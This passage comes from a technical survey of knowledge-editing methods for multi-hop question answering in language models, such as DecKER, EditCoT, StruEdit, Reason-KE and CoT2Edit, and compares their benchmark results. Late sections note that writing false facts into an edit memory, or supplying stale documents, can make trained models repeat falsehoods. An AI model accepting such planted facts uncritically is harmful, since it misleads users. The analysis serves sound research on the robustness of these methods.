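$$S(d_1) > \alpha, \qquad S(d_1) - S(d_2) > \beta.$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5 and $\beta$ to 0.1. The score is a dot product of embeddings, so it can exceed 1. The condition on $\alpha$ requires the best match to be close to the step, and the condition on $\beta$ requires it to stand out from the second-best match. The program treats the step as edited if both conditions hold and as unedited if neither does. If only one holds, the model decides.

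To make that decision, the model reads the original fact, so it can help select a counterfactual edit without reading the edit itself. For the British capital, the prompt would contain "The capital of the United Kingdom is London" and the step "The capital of the United Kingdom is", followed by a blank. The model answers yes or no to whether the fact supports filling the blank. A "yes" means that the edit concerns this step, so the program inserts the edited object.

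Suppose, using invented scores, that the first step of the running example retrieves the edit to the show's origin with a score of 1.90 and the runner-up scores 1.30. Both conditions hold, so the program writes "United Kingdom" wherever blank 1 occurs. On the second step, the edit to the British capital scores 1.72 and an edit to the British head of government scores 1.66. The best score is high enough, but the gap of 0.06 is too small, so the model reads the original fact about London and answers yes. The program then writes "Angri".

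The process ends there because no blanks remain. In both PokeMQA traces described earlier, the model found the right answer and then kept going, which DecKER's program would prevent.

When no edit applies, the model fills the blank from parametric knowledge, using only the one sentence and the type. This suits MQuAKE's answer key. In the WALL-E question, the model would complete a sentence about James Watt's employer that doesn't mention a film or suggest Pixar. But with so little context, the model also can't work out what else an edit might imply, which some users would want it to do.

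### Choosing among several plans

The base version of DecKER uses the model's most probable plan and retries once if the plan's format is wrong. A fuller version samples six plans and filters them twice.

The first filter measures the model's uncertainty while it writes the plan. For each token, the predictive entropy is

$$PE = -\sum_{w \in W} p(w) \log p(w),$$

where $W$ is the vocabulary and $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$. The entropy is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability, and about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. DecKER averages this over each plan and keeps the three plans with the lowest averages. It fills those three and asks the model whether each entity matches its assigned type. The answer comes from the plan with the highest share of matches.

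Neither filter tests whether the plan fits the question. A plan to find the largest city instead of the capital would pass the type check, and the model could write it with high confidence. Ties must also be common, since a plan with two blanks can only have a type score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

Wang and colleagues removed each filter in turn. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 59.9% for the complete version, 60.2% without the entropy filter, and 58.1% without the type check. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 59.0% for the complete version, so differences of about a point mean little. The entropy filter does save time, because only half the plans need filling.

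Sampling made more difference with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Its single most probable plan led to 42.1% accuracy, a random choice among six plans gave 47.1%, and the full selection gave 49.8%. Five of the 7.7 points gained came from sampling alone. This may be because the model's most probable plan was often malformed.

Wang and colleagues also tested the combined rule for detecting edits against each of its parts on 300 questions. Every part did worse alone, and the model's own judgement did worst. Guo and colleagues had found a similar weakness in Llama 3 8B when it judged its own answers in Tree of Edit.

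### Results for DecKER

The table shows multi-hop accuracy in per cent, with all edits in memory. MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2 is the repaired 3,000-case set of counterfactual edits, and MQuAKE-T contains the real updates.

| Model | Method | MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2 | MQuAKE-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PokeMQA | 16.8 | 77.8 |
| | EditCoT | 36.0 | 74.6 |
| | RAE | 54.3 | 50.9 |
| | DecKER, one plan | 57.8 | 80.9 |
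| | DecKER, six plans | 59.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PokeMQA | 7.1 | 45.3 |
| | EditCoT | 26.2 | 74.5 |
| | RAE | 38.3 | 28.7 |
| | DecKER, one plan | 42.1 | 67.7 |
| | DecKER, six plans | 49.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | PokeMQA | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| | EditCoT | 37.0 | 82.7 |
| | DecKER, one plan | 50.8 | 81.4 |
| | DecKER, six plans | 56.6 | 83.6 |

DecKER scores far higher than PokeMQA and EditCoT on counterfactual edits, but with Llama-3.1-8B its single-plan version beats RAE by only 3.5 points. RAE also limits what the model can do next, because it follows the links of a knowledge graph. Its strong score is consistent with the view that a stable plan matters. However, RAE is much slower, taking more than 24 seconds per question, while the single-plan version of DecKER was the fastest in-context method tested.

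Knowledge conflict probably doesn't explain all of the large gap to PokeMQA. When Wang and colleagues ran 300 of the questions on GPT-4o-mini, PokeMQA reached 51.3%, compared with 69.7% for DecKER and 67.0% for RAE. This test used a smaller memory, which makes retrieval easier, but small models may also have trouble with PokeMQA's long prompt format. DecKER's lead over RAE here is eight questions, too few to show which is better.

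DecKER scores lower than EditCoT on real updates with Qwen2.5-7B, at 70.8% compared with 74.5%, even when it uses six plans. A likely reason is that Qwen2.5 learned many of these updates in training. EditCoT starts from the model's own answer, which may already be right, while DecKER needs a well-formed plan even for a question the model could answer directly. With the larger Qwen model, EditCoT still beats DecKER with one plan, but DecKER scores slightly higher with six.

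Wang and colleagues also repeated their comparison of relation lists before and after editing, in which no earlier method had scored above 0.65. They report complete consistency for DecKER and say this explains its strong performance. But DecKER uses the same plan in both runs, so the two lists must match. The score is therefore not evidence that DecKER plans well, since a plan to look up the show's presenter instead of its country would also score perfectly.

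In the same test, DecKER's accuracy fell only slightly when edited facts replaced the original ones in memory. This result is more useful, but it doesn't show which part of the method helps. DecKER writes the plan before retrieving any facts, and it also has a program copy the answers, isolates each step from the others and uses its own rule for detecting edits. Showing the model the edited facts while it writes the plan, with everything else unchanged, would measure the effect of planning first. Hop-wise accuracy, which Wang and colleagues don't report, would also show how often the plans are right.

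### Rewriting a finished chain

EditCoT, introduced in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), has the model answer the question directly and then write a chain of thought that supports its answer. Wang, Su and colleagues chose this order to get a complete chain with no blanks, even if the answer is out of date. For the running question, the chain would be "American Ninja Warrior originated in the United States. The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C."

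The system uses each step of the chain as a query to search the memory. If the memory pairs every edit with the fact it replaced, the system searches the replaced facts, because an outdated chain should resemble those most closely. Here the first step matches the old fact about the show's origin, which is paired with the edit naming the United Kingdom. The unedited model then classifies the edit as contradicting the chain, supporting it or being unrelated to it.

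If there is a contradiction, the question, the old chain and the new fact go to an editor, a copy of the model with extra training. The editor might write "American Ninja Warrior originated in the United Kingdom. The capital of the United Kingdom is London." It has to supply "London" itself, since the old chain didn't mention the British capital. A search can find the edit to that capital only by using this new second step. In the next round, the editor changes "London" to "Angri".

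The rounds continue until the system finds no more conflicts or reaches a limit. The unedited model then answers the question with the final chain in its prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to give the new chain more weight, because the chain often conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. A model could still reject "Angri" at this stage.

Wang and colleagues needed an explicit search for conflicts because a model's uncertainty is a poor sign that a fact has changed. Models tend to repeat an outdated fact consistently, so their sampled answers agree even when an edit applies. An earlier method, Verify-and-Edit, revises a chain when several sampled answers disagree. On the counterfactual MQuAKE cases, it triggered a revision 37% of the time, compared with 95% for EditCoT's search.

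### Training the editor on diverging chains

Wang and colleagues built the editor's training data automatically from 14,810 questions in HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions written by people. They used pairs of chains that begin the same way and then diverge:

1. The model reads five Wikipedia paragraphs related to a question and writes a chain and an answer.
2. For each step $k$ of that chain, the model receives only the first $k-1$ steps, without the paragraphs, and continues from there.
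3. The system keeps a pair of chains if the final answers conflict and the first steps at which the chains differ also conflict.
4. The model restates the differing step from the Wikipedia-based chain as a plain fact.

In an invented example, the Wikipedia-based chain states that a film's director is Ana Ruiz, that Ruiz was born in Chile, and that the capital of Chile is Santiago. Given only the first step, the model continues the chain with Spain as her birthplace and Madrid as the capital. The editor's training input is the question, the chain ending in Madrid, and the new fact that Ruiz was born in Chile, and its target output is the chain ending in Santiago. From examples like this, the editor learns to keep the steps before the change and redo the ones after it.

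Only 459 pairs from Llama 3 8B and 316 from Qwen2.5-14B passed the filters. The researchers used 80% of these for a single pass of training. An editor trained on 50 pairs did nearly as well as one trained on all 316, scoring 39.0% compared with 40.3% on 300 MQuAKE questions, a difference of four questions.

The training does matter, though. Replacing the editor with the untrained model and a prompt lowered accuracy on those 300 questions from 40.3% to 29.7% with Llama 3 8B and to 26.7% with Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the conflict check lowered accuracy to 32.3% and 33.0%, respectively.

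The editor's gains could have come from facts it learned from HotpotQA rather than from learning to revise. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the answering model on the same correct chains and ran the older methods with it. MeLLo's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 12.6%, and PokeMQA's fell from 26.1% to 24.8%, so the extra facts explain little of the editor's gains. The editor also handles counterfactual edits, even though the new facts in the training data came from Wikipedia and should mostly be true.

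### Conflicts over facts and conflicts over reasoning paths

Wang and colleagues distinguish conflicts over a fact from conflicts over the reasoning path. Methods such as context-aware decoding address conflicts over a fact by comparing each token's probability with and without the supplied text, then favouring tokens that the text makes more likely. This helps when a model would otherwise ignore the edit and write "London".

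But a model can also take in the edited fact and then use its reasoning to clarify or correct it. Because the model hasn't overlooked the text, making it attend more closely won't solve the problem and might even do harm. The question "Is Angri the correct capital?" is much more likely when the prompt mentions Angri, so a method that favours tokens the prompt makes more likely could encourage the question that derails the reasoning.

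This distinction explains why paying more attention to an edit doesn't necessarily improve reasoning from it. But it doesn't establish that EditCoT solves the reasoning problem, because EditCoT's experiments measure final answers and don't count path conflicts separately. The later DecKER study found that EditCoT's chains often followed different relations after editing, and the one-sentence chain about Regina Ip lost a hop. EditCoT's editor can delete a sentence because it can rewrite the whole chain, whereas DecKER's program can change only the blanks.

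### Where EditCoT succeeds and fails

On the original 3,000 counterfactual MQuAKE cases, EditCoT scored 35.4% with Llama 3 8B, ahead of PokeMQA's 26.1% but well behind the 54.1% of RAE, which could look up unedited facts in Wikidata. With Qwen2.5-14B, EditCoT scored highest at 34.2%, compared with 26.9% for RAE and 5.3% for PokeMQA. With GPT-4o as the answering model and an editor based on Llama 3 8B, EditCoT scored 45.0% on 300 questions, so the editor can be much smaller than the answering model.

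EditCoT's main advantage is that it accepts edits written in ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues tested it on DUNE, where edits are statements or instructions in free text, and on LeKUBE, which covers changes to Chinese law. With Llama 3 8B, it scored between 85.0% and 91.3% on three parts of DUNE and beat every other method tested. On multiple-choice questions about legal scenarios, Qwen2.5-14B scored 58.3% with EditCoT and 47.2% with the retrieved text alone. On true-or-false questions about changed statutes, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 69.5% and 69.2%.

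Editing also lowered scores on questions unrelated to the stored edits. On such questions in DUNE, Llama 3 8B scored 65.2% before editing, 59.7% with EditCoT, 45.6% with PokeMQA, and 34.3% with simple retrieval.

A separate evaluation by Wu and colleagues suggests that irrelevant facts are a serious problem for multi-hop questions. With Llama 3 8B, EditCoT answered 51.3% of MQuAKE questions correctly when only relevant edits were available, but 23.1% after the researchers added irrelevant facts. On DUNE, similar additions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by at most about three points. EditCoT's developers measured 35.4% with Llama 3 8B even with thousands of edits in memory, so some of the fall to 23.1% may come from how Wu and colleagues set up the search.

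One of the developers' examples shows how an irrelevant fact can do such damage. The question asks which sport is associated with the employer of John Farrell, and the edit moves Farrell from the Boston Red Sox to FC Groningen. After one round, the chain correctly ended in association football. The retriever then returned an edit linking a different club, AGOVV Apeldoorn, to baseball. The model classified this as a conflict, and the editor rewrote the chain to make Farrell the manager of Apeldoorn. Wang and colleagues found only one or two such cases among about 200 they inspected.

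Faulty initial chains were more common. Another question was where the sport played by the club NK Nafta Lendava originated, and the edit moved the origin of association football from England to Hong Kong. The model's chain instead gave the club's location, Slovenia. No step mentioned where football began, so the search found nothing and the wrong chain stayed unchanged. EditCoT can correct the facts in a chain only if the model has chosen the right steps.

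### Keeping only the relations

*STRUEDIT* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discards all the facts in a chain, so it doesn't have to work out which are out of date. The model reasons from its parametric knowledge, then extracts only the starting entity and the list of relations. The system follows those relations through a knowledge graph, a store of linked triples. If the graph words a relation differently, as with "spouse of" and "married to", the model picks the closest match. In the running example, the method would keep *American Ninja Warrior*, "country of origin" and "capital", and read the United Kingdom and Angri from the graph.

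With all the edits available, StruEdit answered 67.3% of MQuAKE-2002 questions correctly using Llama 2 7B. The next best method, DeepEdit, which searches for a chain consistent with the edits, scored 12.9%. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 86.3% and 49.2%. With Llama 2, StruEdit took about two seconds per question, compared with 13 to 22 for MeLLo.

The comparison gives StruEdit an advantage, however. StruEdit takes every hop from the graph, so the graph must contain the unedited facts too, and Bi and colleagues built it from MQuAKE's triples. In the WALL-E question, StruEdit could look up Watt's employer, while MeLLo would need the model to recall it. A user who has stored only the edited facts would have to find a graph of the unedited ones before running StruEdit.

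Planning still causes errors even when the model has the facts. GPT-3.5 scored 97.4% on average when Bi and colleagues gave it the facts as ready-made chains, but 85.3% when it had to extract the starting entity and relations from a question. They attribute drops like this to extraction mistakes.

### Checking a plan before running it

CHECK tries to catch such mistakes before the system looks up any facts. Simon and Ewetz give each relation an input type and an output type, chosen from person, place and thing. For a chain of $n$ relations, the penalty is the number of neighbouring pairs that don't fit together:

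$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output type of } r_i \text{ is the input type of } r_{i+1}, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

"Country of origin" leads from a thing to a place, and "capital" leads from a place to a place. In that order, the penalty is 0. If the model reversed the two, "capital" would produce a place where "country of origin" requires a thing, and the penalty would be 1. CHECK then tries other orders and picks a valid one that moves the fewest relations. If none is valid, it prompts the model for a new chain and raises the temperature, which controls the output's randomness, by 0.1 each time up to 1.0.

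The check works best when a wrong order produces an obvious mismatch. For example, "country" and "continent" can both lead from one place to another, so the check accepts them in either order. It also does little about missing hops. The model produced chains with too few relations more often as questions got longer. Simon and Ewetz think this is probably because their prompt has only four examples, two of which have only two hops.

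With Vicuna-7B, CHECK scored 47.6% on the 3,000 counterfactual cases, compared with 31.0% for PokeMQA. CHECK's accuracy fell to 30.9% when Simon and Ewetz scored each case's three wordings separately, instead of counting a case as correct if any one wording succeeded. Many cases must therefore have succeeded with one wording and failed with another, although the facts and the correct plan were the same. Evidently, checking that a plan's types are in a valid order doesn't ensure that it works when the question is reworded.

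### A separate planner for small models

DecKER relies on the edited model to write its own plan. In *EchoEdit* (2026), Shi, Huang and colleagues objected that small models, such as those with fewer than seven billion parameters, often plan poorly. They used distillation to train a small planner to imitate the subquestions of a larger model such as GPT-4o. They tested EchoEdit only on models with seven and eight billion parameters, so the results don't cover the smaller models they gave as an example. But the weak single plans from Qwen2.5-7B give their objection some support.

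EchoEdit separates planning from edited facts less strictly than DecKER does, because its planner writes one subquestion at a time and receives the earlier answers, including edited ones. For each subquestion, the system gets one answer from a graph and another from a language model that has the edited fact in its prompt. If they disagree, a trained checker chooses between them. If neither is valid, the planner discards the subquestion and writes another.

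The graph comes mainly from Wikidata, with additions from the model's own knowledge. Before answering, a language model revises the graph to reflect what each edit implies. In one of the paper's examples, changing a person's birthplace also changes their nationality. A user may want this second change, but it departs from MQuAKE's answer key.

With Llama-3.1-8B, EchoEdit scored 68.6% on counterfactual edits and 89.4% on real updates, while DecKER scored 58.2% and 81.7%. Removing the planner lowered EchoEdit's score on counterfactual edits to 56.5%, slightly below DecKER's, and removing the graph lowered it to 32.8%. Most of EchoEdit's strength therefore comes from the graph, which supplies facts that DecKER has to get from the model. With Qwen2.5-7B on real updates, EditCoT was again slightly ahead, 75.3% to 74.8%.

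### When a fixed plan is the wrong plan

All the plan-first methods assume that an edit changes the entities in a chain but not the relations. MQuAKE's questions satisfy this assumption by design, but not all questions do. Suppose a user asks how the head of government took office in the country where *American Ninja Warrior* originated. A plan written for the United States might include looking up the winner of a presidential election. If an edit changes the show's country of origin to the United Kingdom, that step no longer applies, because Rishi Sunak became prime minister through a party leadership contest. The model would need a different step, which it can't plan until it has been given the edit.

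One alternative is to revise the plan along the way. *D$^2$Plan* (2026) includes a prompt for writing a new list of remaining subquestions based on the answers so far, though it concerns reasoning with retrieved documents, not knowledge editing. Such a system could switch from elections to leadership contests when it reached the United Kingdom. But the planner's input would then include the edited answers, and the conflict that DecKER avoids could return. A compromise would be to revise the plan only when a step has no sensible answer.

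A plan can also divide the question in the wrong places. DecKER writes its steps without consulting the memory, so a step about the First Lady can miss an edit to the president. Liu and colleagues call this edit skipping and designed IRAKE to prevent it. Showing the model IRAKE's atomic questions while it writes the plan might help here too, without introducing a conflicting fact.

DecKER can also fail when a step has several correct entities. Wang and colleagues assume that each step has one entity to fill in, which is reasonable for MQuAKE but not for relations such as siblings. If an edit adds a sibling, DecKER would fill the blank with that name and lose the others. A question about the eldest sibling would then get the wrong answer, even though the plan and the retrieved edit were correct. Handling such questions would require blanks that hold lists, and edits that distinguish adding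 an object from replacing one.

DecKER, StruEdit and CHECK also need edits as triples, because a program has to copy the new object into the chain. Many real changes arrive as prose, such as an amended statute or a news report. The benchmark UnKEBench covers this case with 1,000 counterfactual entries. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes them as long texts, each with a main question and several narrower ones. EditCoT can accept such a text as new knowledge, though its editor was trained on single facts.

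Another option is to extract the edited facts from the prose first. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) builds training examples in which a model extracts the relevant edited fact from a passage and then reasons from it to the answer. A similar step could supply DecKER with objects to copy. But the extracting model would have to restate the edited fact, and it could "correct" Angri to London before the fact reached the memory.

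## Training a model to reason from edited facts

The methods described so far leave the answering model unchanged and control what it reads at each step. The alternative is to train the model on many worked examples to accept the edits in its prompt and reason from them. The model learns this general skill instead of storing particular edits, such as "the British capital is Angri", in its weights, so users can supply new edits without retraining it.

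### The four stages of Reason-KE

Wu and colleagues designed Reason-KE to do all the reasoning in a single pass. The model receives a question and a list of edited facts, some of them irrelevant, and writes four stages of reasoning before its answer. In one example, the model must name the capital of the state that contains Roblin Park, given the edited fact that the park is in New South Wales.

1. Acknowledge: the model restates the edit.
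2. Judge relevance: the model notes that the question depends on which state the park is in, so the edit matters.
3. Apply or ignore: the model states that it will use the park's new location.
4. Reason: the model adds from parametric knowledge that the capital of New South Wales is Sydney, and answers "Sydney".

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to make the training examples. For each of the 9,218 cases in MQuAKE-CF, they gave it the edits, the question and the correct answer, and had it write out the four stages. Because DeepSeek-R1 only had to justify the answer it was given, every reasoning chain leads to the answer that follows from the edits. One example in ten also contained two or four distractors, which are edits irrelevant to the question. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce these chains took about two hours on four processors.

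On the 3,000-case test set, the trained model answered 93.8% of questions correctly without distractors, 89.2% with two and 87.5% with four. The 90.2% that Wu and colleagues give as their main result is the average of these. The fall of 6.3 points is also an average. Distractors barely affected two-hop questions, but they lowered accuracy on four-hop questions from 95.6% to 81.1%. (The paper describes the hardest setting both as four distractors per relevant fact and as two, so "four" is best read as a label.)

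Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training examples | No distractors | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Without acknowledging | 92.8 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Without judging relevance | 88.8 | 86.5 | 80.4 |
| Without applying or ignoring | 87.8 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Without the final reasoning | 92.2 | 81.8 | 78.4 |
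| Answer only | 92.0 | 50.6 | 38.4 |

A model trained on answers alone did almost as well as the full version when every supplied fact was relevant, so training a model to accept edits doesn't seem to require written reasoning. The stages help the model choose among edits, and without them accuracy falls below 40% in the hardest setting. Wu and colleagues don't count expressions of doubt or test an untrained Qwen2.5-7B with the same facts in its prompt, so their results don't show how much doubt the training removed.

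The training set may also have included the test questions. Wu and colleagues state that the two sets don't overlap, but Zhong and colleagues drew the 3,000 test cases from the same 9,218 that Reason-KE trained on. The model still averaged 84.8% in a smaller run with only 1,000 training chains, written by Llama 3 8B. A random 1,000 of the 9,218 cases would include about 325 of the test questions, or 11%, so memorised questions can't explain most of that score.

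### Answers already present in the edits

In 1,852 of the 3,000 test cases, the final answer is the object of one of the supplied edits. The *American Ninja Warrior* question has this form, since one of its edits names the answer, Angri. A model could do well on such cases by picking a likely answer from the edits, without following the chain.

Wu and colleagues tested for this shortcut by scoring these cases separately and adding distractors, which give a model more wrong answers to pick from. EditCoT's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 27.3% and RAE's from 95.0% to 85.2%, while Reason-KE's fell only from 97.1% to 96.7%. They conclude that Reason-KE doesn't depend on leaked answers. But a model that found the most relevant edit and copied its object would also pass this test.

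The other 1,148 cases are more informative because their last hop has no edit, so the model must recall that fact itself. Wu and colleagues don't report these cases separately, but subtraction gives the scores. Without distractors, the model got about 2,815 cases right. Of those, 1,798 had the answer in the prompt, which leaves about 1,017 of the 1,148, or 88.6%. The same calculation with four distractors gives 72.7%. Distractors therefore lower accuracy almost entirely on questions whose answer isn't in the prompt, perhaps because the model uses an irrelevant edit when it should rely on its parametric knowledge.

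### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A model trained on finished reasoning chains may learn their format without learning to reason soundly. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer is headquartered. Reason-KE used the edit but then answered "Houston" instead of "Washington, D.C." The paper presents this as parametric knowledge overriding a new fact, but no edit concerned NASA's headquarters, so the error is an ordinary failure to recall an unedited fact.

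Their remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model first learns a new format from 718 examples. It acknowledges the facts, breaks the question into subquestions and answers them in order. An attempt in the wrong format scores −1. Otherwise the score is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{outcome}},$$

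where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. $R_{\text{outcome}}$ measures how well the final answer matches the correct one. $R_{\text{process}}$ combines three checks: whether the number of subquestions is right, how close their meaning is to the reference subquestions, and what share of the intermediate answers are correct. Suppose the model handles the *American Ninja Warrior* question with one subquestion that covers both hops, and answers "Angri". It would get full marks for the outcome but lose marks for the process, because the plan has two hops.

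Wu and colleagues added the rewards one at a time. The figures are percentages, averaged over the three distractor settings.

| Training | Final answer correct | Number of hops correct | Intermediate answers correct | Format valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 81.9 | 21.1 | 14.1 | 84.9 |
| Plus reward for the final answer | 94.7 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 73.5 |
| Plus format check | 95.6 | 39.8 | 29.7 | 99.8 |
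| Plus number of hops | 95.4 | 90.2 | 78.2 | 100.0 |
| Plus intermediate answers | 95.6 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| Plus similarity of subquestions | 95.5 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 100.0 |

Rewarding only the final answer raised its accuracy by almost 13 points but left the intermediate steps poor. Wu and colleagues call this a collapse of reasoning, but the steps were already poor before this training. Afterward, the share of outputs with the right number of hops fell by only two points, and intermediate answers improved slightly.

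The process rewards repaired them, yet final accuracy hardly changed after the format check. Their benefit is a chain that a reader can inspect to find where an answer went wrong. However, they require reference subquestions and intermediate answers for every training question, which MQuAKE supplies but most collections of real questions don't.

### Comparison with earlier methods on the same questions

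Wu and colleagues ran RAE and EditCoT on the same models and questions as their own methods. The table shows multi-hop accuracy in per cent on the 3,000 counterfactual cases.

| Model | Method | No distractors | Four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | EditCoT | 62.6 | 33.9 |
| | RAE | 78.8 | 67.9 |
| | Reason-KE | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| | Reason-KE++ | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | EditCoT | 51.3 | 24.2 |
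| | RAE | 85.2 | 79.0 |
| | Reason-KE | 94.4 | 87.5 |
| | Reason-KE++ | 95.9 | 91.0 |

Training has a clear advantage here, though some of that advantage may come from practice on the same kind of question. The results aren't comparable with those for IRAKE or DecKER, which had to find each edit among thousands. Reason-KE and Reason-KE++ receive the right edits in the prompt along with a few wrong ones, so a user with a large edit memory would still need a retriever.

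Results were more mixed on DUNE, which neither method used for training. With Qwen2.5-7B, Reason-KE averaged 84.0% on new information and 81.2% on scientific questions, compared with 79.9% and 81.0% for EditCoT. Reason-KE++ reached 91.0% and 91.9%, which suggests that its longer training taught the model something more general than how to answer MQuAKE questions.

### CoT2Edit and edits written as prose

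Unlike Reason-KE, the CoT2Edit method from *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* searches a memory of edits and includes edits written as running text in its training.

A large model such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek writes the training chains from 2,000 MQuAKE cases and roughly 1,000 prose versions, and the researchers keep only the chains with correct answers. Each step in a chain is labeled with its source. For example, one question is about which continent the economist Leonid Kantorovich died on, and an edit moves Moscow to Antarctica. The first step, that Kantorovich died in Moscow, is labeled "According to my knowledge", and the next, that Moscow is in Antarctica, is labeled "According to the Edit Fact". When the edit is given in prose, the chain starts by extracting the edited fact.

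Supervised training on these chains takes less than an hour. Reinforcement learning then uses about 10,000 more questions built from entities and relations in HotpotQA. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score depends on a correct final answer and the right format, including words such as "step" and "knowledge", but not on whether the intermediate steps are correct. Given what happened to Reason-KE++ under a similar reward, CoT2Edit's chains may be less accurate than its answers. The paper doesn't report hop-wise accuracy.

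When a user asks a question, the retriever finds the stored fact most similar to it, and the model reasons from that fact. Searching with the whole question can miss an edit in the middle of a chain, a problem IRAKE addresses by searching repeatedly. The main MQuAKE score avoids this problem because the model receives all the supporting facts. On that score, with Llama 3 8B, CoT2Edit reached 92.0%, compared with 78.7% for EditCoT and 65.4% for IKE, which puts edits in the prompt without training. LTE, an earlier method that trains a model to answer from edits without a reasoning path, scored 74.5%.

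EditCoT's 78.7% is far above its scores with the same model in the earlier tests, so such figures mean little outside their own tables.

The results on prose are percentages of correct answers with Llama 3 8B on two collections. One contains counterfactual edits rewritten as short texts, and the other, WikiUpdate, contains real changes from Wikipedia.

| Method | Counterfactual text | Same, question reworded | WikiUpdate |
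|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 75.0 | 65.7 | 63.7 |
| LTE | 87.5 | 75.1 | 80.2 |
| EditCoT | 84.6 | 80.8 | 74.4 |
| CoT2Edit | 93.6 | 79.8 | 85.9 |

Without training, CoT2Edit answered only 50.4% of the direct questions about counterfactual texts, so the training accounts for much of its success. CoT2Edit didn't beat EditCoT on reworded questions.

One case suggests that the training teaches the model to combine an edited fact with its own knowledge. An invented passage describes Donald Trump as the British prime minister, and the model must name the prime minister's wife. Before training, the model accepted the edit but didn't draw on its own knowledge, replying that the passage didn't mention a wife. After training, it answered "Melania Trump". It also misquoted the passage, calling Trump the "President in the United Kingdom", an error that the final score doesn't reflect.

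### Whether a trained model also accepts false facts

All three methods train a model to judge whether an edit is relevant, but not whether it is true. In their training data, the right answer always follows from the edits, however absurd they are, so training never rewards the model for questioning a relevant edit, even when doubt would be reasonable.

CoT2Edit describes giving the trained model the statement that Adolf Hitler was a saint and asking for its opinion of him. The original model had called Hitler a criminal, but the trained one answered that he "was a great contributor to human history". The paper presents this as evidence of controllability. The prompt told the model to follow the supplied sentiment, so the training may not be the only cause. But anyone who can write to the edit memory could exploit the same behaviour.

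Training also had a milder drawback, which was that it changed some answers unrelated to the edits. The researchers tested for this on ZsRE, a collection of factual questions, and the untrained system scored 100% for preserving such answers. After training, the scores were 73.1% for Llama 3 8B, 83.2% for Falcon3-10B and 85.6% for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage did less damage, with scores of 80.2%, 88.8% and 90.0% respectively. One plausible cause is that the retriever returns an irrelevant edit and the trained model uses it anyway.

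Other researchers train models to rely on supplied text. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic questions. Some of the questions come with passages that contradict common sense, so that the model can't find the expected answer in its parametric knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds ConFiQA, another set of counterfactual passages, to its training data for the same reason. It cites earlier evidence that such examples shift a model's reliance from its parameters to the text. This shift helps users when their documents are accurate, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat any errors in them.

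Training can also push a model the other way, toward its internal knowledge. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained models on equal numbers of correct and false passages. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, has the model answer each question with and without the passage. If the answer without the passage is right, training makes the model more likely to give that answer when the passage is present. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy (%) on multi-hop questions.

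| Training | False passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.9 | 77.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 43.9 | 75.1 |

On questions the model could answer unaided, Knowledgeable-R1 raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 89.6% when the passages provided were false. A model can evidently learn to resist false text while still using most correct text.

This doesn't solve knowledge editing, however. The false passages come from ConFiQA, the same collection that *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses to teach models to follow the text. In the running example, Knowledgeable-R1 would reward "London", and Reason-KE would reward "Angri". A model that checks passages against its parametric knowledge may also reject real updates. On one set of questions where the model was wrong and the passage was right, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 69.1%, compared with 72.2%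 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference is small, but the test doesn't separate facts that changed after training from facts the model never knew.

### Learning to weigh dates and sources

To tell an update from a hoax, a model needs information beyond the fact itself, such as who stated it and when. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how models use dates. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They then added an outdated document to questions that models had answered correctly without one. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Instructing the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Newer models were also affected. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

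For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the question was asked. The models' answers changed little. But once they stated explicitly in the prompt when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. An edit memory could use this result without any training by storing an expiry date with each fact and adding a note to the prompt on whether the fact still applies.

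Models make even less use of a source's reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different number. The correlation between the site's reliability and the size of the model's revision was at most 0.06, where 1 would mean a perfect preference for reliable sites. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, did no better.

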